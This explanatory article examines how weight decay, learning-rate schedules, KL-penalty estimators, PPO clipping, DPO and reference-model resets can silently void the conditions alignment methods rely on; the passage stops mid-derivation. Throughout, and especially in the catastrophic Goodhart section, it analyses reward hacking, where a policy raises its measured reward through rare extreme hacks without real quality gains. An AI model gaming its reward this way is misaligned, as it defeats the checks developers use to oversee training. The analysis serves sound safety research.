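# How learning-rate schedules and regularizers break the conditions that alignment methods depend on

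## What alignment methods assume about training, and what changes during a run

Alignment methods train an AI model to behave as its developers intend. Many of them rest on an argument that works only under some condition, and ordinary parts of the training recipe can break that condition partway through a run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) reports a simple example from the company Gnani.AI. Engineers extended a language model's vocabulary and meant to freeze the weights of the old entries by setting their gradients to zero. Those weights still drifted by about 4% over 8,000 updates because weight decay, a separate part of the update rule, kept shrinking them.

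The engineers there wanted to protect the model's English, not its safety, but alignment methods that freeze part of a model make the same assumption. Other alignment methods assume that the model stays close to an earlier version of itself or that a training signal never disappears.

### Guarantees, preconditions and silent violations

The *guarantee* of a method is the result its designers claim for it, sometimes supported by a theorem but more often by an informal argument. A *precondition* is a condition that must hold for the guarantee, or the argument for it, to apply. At Gnani.AI, the intended guarantee was that training on new vocabulary would not disturb the inherited model, and one precondition was that the old vocabulary weights did not change.

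A *silent violation* happens when a precondition stops holding while the loss and the other figures that engineers usually watch look normal. The loss is the number that training lowers, and for a language model it usually measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It doesn't measure the precondition unless someone adds a term for it, and very different weights can produce the same loss. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly identical loss curves from runs with very different learning rates and weight sizes, provided the ratio of the two matched.

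Measuring the loss on text held back from training does not solve this. When Raj and colleagues chose a learning rate for a later stage, the held-out loss was better at a rate ten times higher than the one that best preserved English skill. Their held-out text, like the training text, was mostly in Indian languages, so the loss improved with fast adaptation and barely reflected the decline in English. Whether a team notices a violation therefore depends on what it measures. Engineers who compared the frozen weights with a saved copy after every step would easily see the same drift.

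### One training step

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. In one training step, the program computes the loss on a batch of examples and then the *gradient*, which is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight alone increased slightly. The simplest update multiplies the gradient by the *learning rate*, a small number that sets the size of the step, and subtracts the result from the weights.

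AdamW, a common optimizer that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, does two things at each step. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t\,\lambda\,\theta_t .$$

Here $\theta_t$ is a weight at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. In the middle term, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight whose gradients are consistently small still takes steps of roughly the usual size. With the common setting, $\hat m_t$ keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step, so earlier gradients continue to move a weight for a few dozen steps after its gradient drops to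 zero mid-run.

The last term is *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. It is a *regularizer*, a part of training that restrains the weights or the model's behaviour instead of teaching the task. Its coefficient $\lambda$ is typically 0.1 for large language models. The term does not contain the gradient, so when the gradient is zero, the middle term disappears but the weights still decay.

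AdamW separates weight decay from Adam's scaling of the gradient. Earlier practice added a penalty on large weights to the loss, so Adam divided the penalty's gradient, along with the rest of the gradient, by a running estimate of each weight's gradient size. Weights with a history of large gradients therefore shrank less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the decay outside this division so that all weights shrink at the same rate.

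Two versions of the weight decay rule are in use, and the same coefficient has a different effect in each. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) points out that PyTorch, a widely used software library, multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, while the original version leaves the base learning rate out of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.00026, a coefficient of 0.1 removes 0.0026% of a weight per step in PyTorch and 10% in the original version. In both versions, a schedule that lowers the learning rate during the run lowers the decay in the same proportion.

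Kosson and colleagues also argue that weight decay acts mainly as a second learning-rate setting. Gradient steps tend to make the weights grow and decay shrinks them, and the two effects balance when the weights reach a size proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. Each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Lowering the learning rate therefore makes the weights change more slowly and also reduces the size they drift towards.

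### How the learning rate changes over a run

Almost no large run keeps one learning rate throughout. The *learning-rate schedule* is the rule by which it changes. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the most common choice as a linear *warmup* followed by a cosine or linear decline, and calls the design more a matter of practice than of theory. Warmup raises the rate from near zero to its peak, often over a couple of thousand steps. This steadies the erratic gradients of early training and so permits a higher peak. In *cosine decay* the rate then falls slowly, faster in the middle, and slowly again at the end:

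$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\,(1+\cos \pi s),$$

where $s$ runs from 0 at the start of the decline to 1 at its end. *Annealing* is the general word for lowering a quantity gradually like this, whether the quantity is the learning rate or the coefficient of a penalty.

The final learning rate matters for alignment methods. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) says that the usual cosine schedule ends at 10% of the peak, and recommends linear decay to zero because it gives a lower final loss. A corrective signal can still change the model slowly at 10% of the peak, but at zero both terms of the AdamW update vanish, so even a strong signal has no effect.

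A third pattern holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Cosine decay requires developers to choose a stopping point in advance, which is awkward when they don't yet know how long the run will last. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup that avoids this: the main run stayed at a constant rate, and whenever the developers needed a finished model, they made a copy and lowered the rate to zero only for that copy. The finished model's weights therefore differ from the main run's, so developers also have to check the copy to know whether a precondition holds in the finished model.

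The *accumulated learning rate* is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, $\sum_t \eta_t$. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, argue that this sum tracks training progress better than the number of updates does. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a run on 45 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image data) with a fixed batch of 100.6 million tokens per step, or about 447,000 steps. The shares below, calculated from the run's published settings, show how much the two measures can differ.

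| Stage | Learning rate | Share of steps | Share of accumulated learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup, 2,000 steps | 0 to 0.00026 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Constant, to 28 trillion tokens | 0.00026 | 61.8% | 79.4% |
| Cosine decay, to 40 trillion | 0.00026 to 0.000026 | 26.7% | 18.9% |
| Constant, to 45 trillion | 0.000026 | 11.1% | 1.4% |

The last ninth of the run contributes about a seventieth of the accumulated learning rate. So a precondition that weakens as the weights move, such as closeness to a starting point, weakens most early, while the rate is high. A precondition that depends on the model still being able to respond to a signal is more at risk late in the run. The accumulated learning rate is a rough measure, because successive steps can cancel each other and a short move in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a long one elsewhere.

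### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Many alignment methods use reinforcement learning, where the language model is called the *policy*. A policy is a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method in its title, RLHF, into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which of several responses is better and train a *reward model* to predict them. Third, they generate responses with the policy, score these with the reward model, and update the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

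The score is only a stand-in for what people want. If training pushes hard enough, it keeps rising while the responses get worse, for instance because long and confident answers happen to score well. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The standard defence is to keep the policy near a *reference model*, usually the instruction-following model from which the reinforcement learning started. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*,

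$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference is zero when both give every response the same probability, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. If the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one.

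The sum above weights each response by how often the policy gives it, so a training program can estimate the divergence by sampling from the policy and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to each sample. A response that the policy gives often but the reference would almost never give adds a lot to the divergence. The estimate covers only the prompts in the training set, so a small value does not limit how far the policy can move from the reference on other prompts.

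### Penalties and constraints

Most RLHF programs subtract the divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is a coefficient that the developers choose. This is a *penalty*. A *constraint* would instead require the divergence to stay below a stated level, say 10 nats, and would rule out any policy above it, whatever its reward.

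The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ tends to keep the policy closer, but the resulting divergence also depends on the rewards. In theory, the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Because this depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, doubling every reward score changes the best policy exactly as halving $\beta$ would. An argument that needs the policy to stay within 10 nats of the reference therefore can't rely on the penalty alone.

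Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties suit preferences, not hard requirements. In convex problems, some penalty coefficient gives the same answer as the constraint, though one has to know which. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and there may be no such coefficient. In their toy example, the goal is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit such as 0.5. The right answer is $x=\pi/6$, but if a penalty $c\sin x$ replaces the limit, no value of $c$ gives that answer. Any $c$ below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any $c$ above 1 gives $x=0$, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ much larger than necessary.

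They also object that penalties weaken accountability, and for silent violations this is perhaps the more important objection. Raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes it but can look like routine tuning.

Constraints have drawbacks too. A common way to impose a constraint is to replace the fixed coefficient with a *multiplier* that the program raises while the model exceeds the limit and lowers while the model is below it. This adds a second process that has to work throughout the run. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data.

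### Where violations come from

Violations of these conditions have four sources, which call for different repairs. The schedule is the cause if keeping the learning rate or another annealed quantity constant would have preserved the condition. A regularizer is the cause if the condition would have held without it, as at Gnani.AI, where the weight decay did exactly what its formula prescribes. In other runs, developers deliberately change the recipe, for example by substituting a new reference model, and the original argument no longer applies. The fourth source is a programming error, where the code departs from the method as written, though the method itself may be sound.

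A condition can fail from several causes acting together. The learning rate multiplies the weight decay term, so the schedule sets how fast the regularizer acts. An engineer who believes that a zero gradient freezes a weight misunderstands the optimizer, even if the code runs as written, because weight decay can still change it. A useful way to identify the cause is to ask which single change would have preserved the condition.

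The evidence for the known cases varies in strength. Engineers at Gnani.AI measured the drift in an actual run and traced it to one term of the update. Other researchers have measured a failure without isolating its cause, or have shown it only in small models. For some preconditions, the only evidence is a derivation from the update rule, which can establish that a condition may fail but not how often it fails in practice or how much harm results.

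## A limit on KL divergence that is penalized but never enforced

If developers held the KL divergence below a fixed number, they could calculate how far the policy's behaviour can differ from the reference model's. For any event $A$, such as the response containing a threat, *Pinsker's inequality* gives

$$\big|\pi(A\mid x)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)\big| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/2}\,,$$

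with the divergence in nats. At 0.02 nats, no behaviour can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points. At 2 nats it is 100 points, which is true of any two models, so the inequality guarantees nothing from there on. A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, never quite reaches 100 points, but at 2 nats it still allows a change of 93.

Even a small divergence allows rare behaviour to become much more common. Raising the probability of a response from one in a million to one in a hundred can add as little as 0.08 nats of divergence. The inequality also applies to each prompt separately, while training programs report an average. An average of 0.1 nats over 1,000 prompts is compatible with 100 nats on one of them.

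The guarantee is therefore useful only if the divergence stays well under 2 nats on every prompt that matters. Common RLHF recipes don't enforce any limit like this.

### Fixed, adaptive and annealed coefficients

A fixed coefficient $\beta$ does imply a limit of a sort. If training leaves the policy with a penalized score at least as good as the reference model's, the penalty cannot exceed the reward gained, so

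$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the limit on KL divergence is 20 nats. Lowering it to 2 nats would require $\beta=0.5$. If the reward model's scores have no upper bound, the formula gives no limit in advance.

Developers of early RLHF programs tried to control the divergence more directly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, and cites early work by Ziegler and colleagues. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) describes a similar rule for the divergence between successive policies. The program multiplies $\beta$ by a constant when the measured divergence is above the target and divides $\beta$ by that constant when it is below.

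The policy can exceed the KL target because the update rule raises the penalty coefficient only after an overshoot. If each correction doubles the coefficient, going from 0.01 to above 0.5 takes six corrections, and the policy may keep moving away in the meantime. The learning rate then limits how fast the policy can return. Late in a cosine schedule, when the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, the same coefficient pulls the policy back roughly a tenth as fast as it would at the peak. This delay follows from the update rule, but how often it matters in real runs is an open question.

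Developers who anneal the coefficient weaken the limit on purpose. If they lower $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 during a run with rewards between 0 and 1, the formula above allows 100 nats at the end instead of 10. The penalty term in the loss is a poor warning of rising divergence, because it is the product of $\beta$ and the divergence. If the divergence grows from 5 to 30 nats over the same period, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

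### Why clipping in PPO does not bound the divergence

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF programs use, has a clipping rule that can be mistaken for a limit on the divergence. The program generates a batch of responses and then takes several gradient steps on it. For each token, it tracks the ratio $w$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was generated. If the token turned out better than expected, the objective rewards a higher $w$ only up to $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, and the token's gradient is zero above that. For tokens that turned out worse than expected, the gradient is zero when $w$ is below $1-\epsilon$.

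Colletti and Holzinger prove that this rule gives exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero inside the band. Outside it, when the policy is still moving in the rewarded direction, the coefficient is just large enough for the penalty to cancel the sample's own gradient. Clipping therefore stops a token from pushing its ratio further out but never pulls the ratio back, and updates from other tokens can carry it well past the band because all tokens share the same weights. They also cite a finding by Ilyas and colleagues that auxiliary optimizations, not the clip, keep successive policies close in practice.

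A more basic problem is that the clip doesn't keep the policy near the reference model. The ratio compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the band resets with every batch. A token whose probability rises by the full 20% in each of 25 batches ends up 95 times as likely as it was at the start, without ever leaving the band.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Training programs have two common ways to estimate the divergence from samples. With $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, the estimators are

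$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho .$$

Both give the right divergence on average. The second is never negative and usually less noisy, so many developers prefer it.

Differentiating the estimate can give the wrong gradient. The weights affect the divergence through both the log-ratio of each response and which responses the policy samples, but automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the effect on the log-ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers. With $k_1$, the captured part of the gradient averages to exactly zero, so the penalty does nothing on average, even though the logged divergence is correct and the coefficient is positive.

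GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts $k_3$ in the loss. The average gradient at each token is then that of the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, and its sampled estimate becomes very noisy where the policy has drifted furthest from the reference. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives one of them probability 0.99 while the reference gives it 0.01. Sampling that token produces a correction with weight 0.01, while sampling the other, which happens once in a hundred samples, produces a correction with weight 99. With five samples, there is a 95% chance that the second token never appears and the policy gets almost no correction.

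Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They varied the estimator, the coefficient and whether they placed the penalty in the loss or in the reward. When the penalty is in the reward, the program treats it as part of the score and does not differentiate it.

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
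|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

The correct version also gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training subject. The problem in the GRPO version is the hardest to notice because its runs looked healthy. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a set of practical lessons, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still has this problem and that the penalty barely regularizes at coefficients that look reasonable. It recommends moving the penalty to the reward until the software libraries correct $k_3$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead proposes keeping the value of $k_3$ but taking the gradient from a third estimator, half the squared log-ratio. That gradient is correct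 on average as long as the samples come from the current policy.

In these cases the stated objective is sound but the code optimizes a different one, so the fault is more like a programming error than a problem with the schedule.

### Clipped estimates

Some programs also clip the log-ratio of each response to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, because a few extreme samples can destabilize training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse what this does to the objective. Clipping reduces the random error from using finitely many prompts and responses. It also adds an error of at most

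$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the log-ratio and the expression in brackets is the amount that clipping removes. More data doesn't shrink this second error. With a threshold of 10, for example, a response at 60 nats incurs the same penalty as one at 10, and moving it to 80 costs nothing more.

Tang and colleagues derive a rule for the threshold that clips the responses that have moved furthest, with the clipped share falling as the number of samples grows. At 95% confidence with four responses per prompt, it clips about 14% of responses with 1,000 prompts and about 4% with 10,000. They present the rule as a heuristic when a team sets the threshold from the same samples. The rule minimizes an upper bound on the total error in measuring the objective, which is a different goal from keeping the policy close to the reference.

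### A flat reading per token can hide a growing divergence

Many training dashboards show the divergence per token, but Pinsker's inequality uses the divergence over the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens, averaged over the policy's responses. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token response has a divergence of 20 nats. If responses grow to 8,000 tokens and the per-token value stays at 0.01, the divergence rises to 80 nats. Keeping it at 2 nats over 8,000 tokens would require 0.00025 nats per token.

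Responses do lengthen like this in reasoning training, sometimes by design. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One project, DeepScaleR, raised its limit on response length from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and another, Skywork-OR1, went up to 32,000. These limits don't show how long typical responses were, but those in a third project, Light-R1, settled at around 9,000 tokens.

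The penalty also may not increase as total divergence grows. GRPO divides each response's loss, including the KL term, by the response's length. At a constant 0.01 nats per token, a response of 8,000 tokens gets the same penalty as one of 2,000, although its total divergence is four times as large.

A divergence of 80 nats puts the policy far outside the range where closeness to the reference model guarantees anything, though it does not show that the model has become worse, since thousands of harmless changes in wording can add up to it. Pinsker's inequality is uninformative at that distance, and so is Tang and colleagues' bound on the harm from a reward model that is less accurate on the policy's new responses than on its training data. Their bound multiplies the reward model's typical error by a factor that is at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ if the training data came from the reference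 model on the same prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.1, the bound is uninformative beyond 4.6 nats, and at 20 nats the factor is more than 22,000.

### Reward hacking at a small divergence

Kwa and colleagues show that even if a team solved all these problems and held the divergence over whole responses at a tenth of a nat, this might still not prevent reward hacking. They write the reward model's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's true quality and $X$ is the error. Whether the limit prevents reward hacking depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

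If the score is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. The construction takes all responses that score above some threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(U>t)} .$$

Suppose $c=10$ and the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives responses that score above the threshold 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. At a threshold of one million, it gives them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold, so a limit on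 the divergence would also limit the score.

When the reward's heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, policies like this have almost the same true quality as the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also suspect that an adaptive coefficient would make the problem worse, because a policy held at a target divergence can still raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme and sacrificing the quality of its other responses to do so.

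The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary penalized training the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would make the construction work. Using the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so heavier tails could still exist.

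Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. If they are also independent of quality, the favourable theorem applies and true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, which would make annealing the coefficient harmless. Kwa and colleagues say that practice seems to violate this independence assumption. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for higher and higher scores leaves average quality no better than before. Researchers have often seen quality fall as the measured reward rises, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and quality.

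Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy-tailed rewards to test this case. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model whose scores they raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. They used a stronger reward model, which was not used in training, as a proxy for true quality. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

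They had better results with a penalty on the *Rényi divergence*,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right],\quad \alpha>1.$$

Rényi divergence of order above 1 averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so rare responses with enormous ratios dominate the average. In the heavy-tailed example above, the divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats at the lower threshold and 18.4 at the higher one. The experiment is a stress test, and the researchers do not claim that ordinary reward models behave this way. Part of the improvement may also come from a stronger penalty overall, since the coefficient was the same and this divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence.

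### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. There is no KL term. The control is implicit, because the loss comes from solving the penalized RLHF objective for its best policy, and $\beta$ is supposed to keep its old role.

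How well this works depends on how much people disagree. If they prefer $y_w$ with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest at

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the best gap is 11 nats when three quarters of people prefer $y_w$ and 46 nats when 99% do. When everyone does, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every preference look certain. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately then has no finite best gap. The gradient shrinks as the gap widens, but this only slows the widening, so the final gap depends largely on the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. When preferences are nearly certain, $\beta$ alone does not fix the KL distance, although Lambert suggests that methods like DPO allow developers to work with fixed KL distances.

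The most direct repair is to give the gap a finite target. Identity preference optimization (Azar et al., 2023) does this by replacing the logistic loss with a squared error around $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$. Developers can also assume that some labels are wrong. If they assume a 5% error rate, the gap that minimizes the logistic loss is 29 nats at the same $\beta$.

Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the probability of both responses can fall while the gap grows. The lost probability goes to responses that are not in the dataset. Lambert describes an added term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response, which counters this but doesn't bound the divergence. Chi-squared preference optimization changes the regularizer and corresponds to the order-2 case of the Rényi penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested.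 The best policy then weights a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially in the reward. If one response is 10 points above the threshold and another is 1 point above, the first gains a factor of 10 over the second, compared with about 8,100 under a KL penalty with $\beta=1$.

### Dropping the penalty, and the case for keeping it

Some developers have stopped using the penalty. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the reasoning projects that left it out and still did well. Open-Reasoner-Zero found in its comparisons that the penalty held back the growth of response length. The Skywork-OR1 team reported that with the penalty, the divergence soon fell towards zero and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the reference model can be removed.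 Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large gains.

These projects mostly train on problems where a program can check the answer. The penalty was originally meant to guard against an unreliable reward model, which is less of a concern here, although models can exploit simple checkers too. Leaving out the penalty is deliberate, so the violation goes unnoticed only if someone later assumes the trained model is close to the original, for instance by reusing the original's safety evaluation.

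Lambert writes that most implementations of RLHF with a learned reward model still use the KL penalty as of 2026, and that a higher coefficient reduces over-optimization at a given divergence but may require more training steps. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can stabilize asynchronous training, where responses come from older copies of the policy. Lambert also describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence, measured on the new task, closely tracked how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

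There are good practical reasons to keep the divergence small, even where no theorem applies, but it is less clear how much the penalty helps. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small divergence of reinforcement learning mainly to training on the model's own responses, which favours nearby solutions even without a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a different regularizer outperformed a KL penalty across several kinds of task and prevented the policy from exploiting an AI judge in mathematics training. This regularizer steers training towards regions where the gradient is small and the reward model tends to be more accurate.

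## A KL penalty whose reference model is replaced during training

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the current reference model, which is the original model only until developers replace it, as they did in several well-known reasoning runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and copying the latest policy into the reference every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, however far the policy has moved from the original model.

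### DeepSeek's settings

DeepSeek reports replacing the reference model every 400 steps in two runs. One trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone and lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400. The other was the first of two reinforcement learning stages for R1, which also had supervised training. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings, so DeepSeek probably replaced the reference four times, but the description doesn't confirm this.

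The omission is awkward because DeepSeek rewarded harmlessness in this second stage. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It describes keeping this phase short, not the KL penalty, as its defence.

With a coefficient of 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty limits divergence from a fixed reference only to 1,000 nats, which was too loose to be a useful guarantee even before the first replacement. R1's first stage also used a clip range of 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so clipping removed a token's gradient only once the token had become 11 times as likely as it was when the batch was generated. A fixed reference would still have pulled the policy weakly but steadily towards the original model, and the replacements removed that pull. Losing it did little harm to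 R1-Zero's safety, because the original was a base model without safety training.

DeepSeek said it replaced the reference model during training because a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps. It aimed to balance room for exploration against stable training.

### Other recipes that reset the reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe training a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on mathematics, code, puzzles and other tasks in eight successive runs. They used a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. They say they did this because the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the same reason for resets in a related method, ProRL, and says that training otherwise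 stalls after a few hundred steps.

When the NVIDIA team extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset the reference model and left the other settings unchanged, validation scores kept improving. But they cleared the optimizer's running averages at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference. In later runs they also changed the data, the reward and the number of samples per prompt.

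Training teams sometimes reset the reference model to a snapshot of the policy after a sudden rise in the measured KL divergence. Such a rise is the warning that the measurement is supposed to give, and the reset erases it by returning the divergence to zero. If the snapshot was taken after the policy went wrong, the penalty will then hold the policy near the faulty version.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied resets to DPO and two similar methods. They call the DPO version Trust Region DPO. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A *soft update* moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's at every step:

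$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, a value they often used, the original model's share of the reference falls to about 0.01% after ten steps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues replace the reference because the DPO loss flattens as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios grows. If the probabilities of both responses have started to fall by then, the decline may be hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference resets the gap to zero, where the loss curves most. They acknowledge that this loosens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original supervised model, but argue that moving away from that model is fine if results improve.

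Resets also weaken the finite target that identity preference optimization sets for the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-ratios add up across rounds, so a target of $1/(2\beta)$ per round becomes $i/(2\beta)$ after $i$ rounds. At the $\beta=0.01$ that Gorbatovski and colleagues used for this method, the target is 50 nats after one round and 150 after three.

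Some newer methods have no long-lived reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) penalizes divergence from the copy of the policy that generated each response, usually a recent checkpoint. This penalty is meant to make training on slightly outdated responses safe, and it does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the original model.

### The best policy after several rounds

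Against a fixed reference, the best policy is, as before,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

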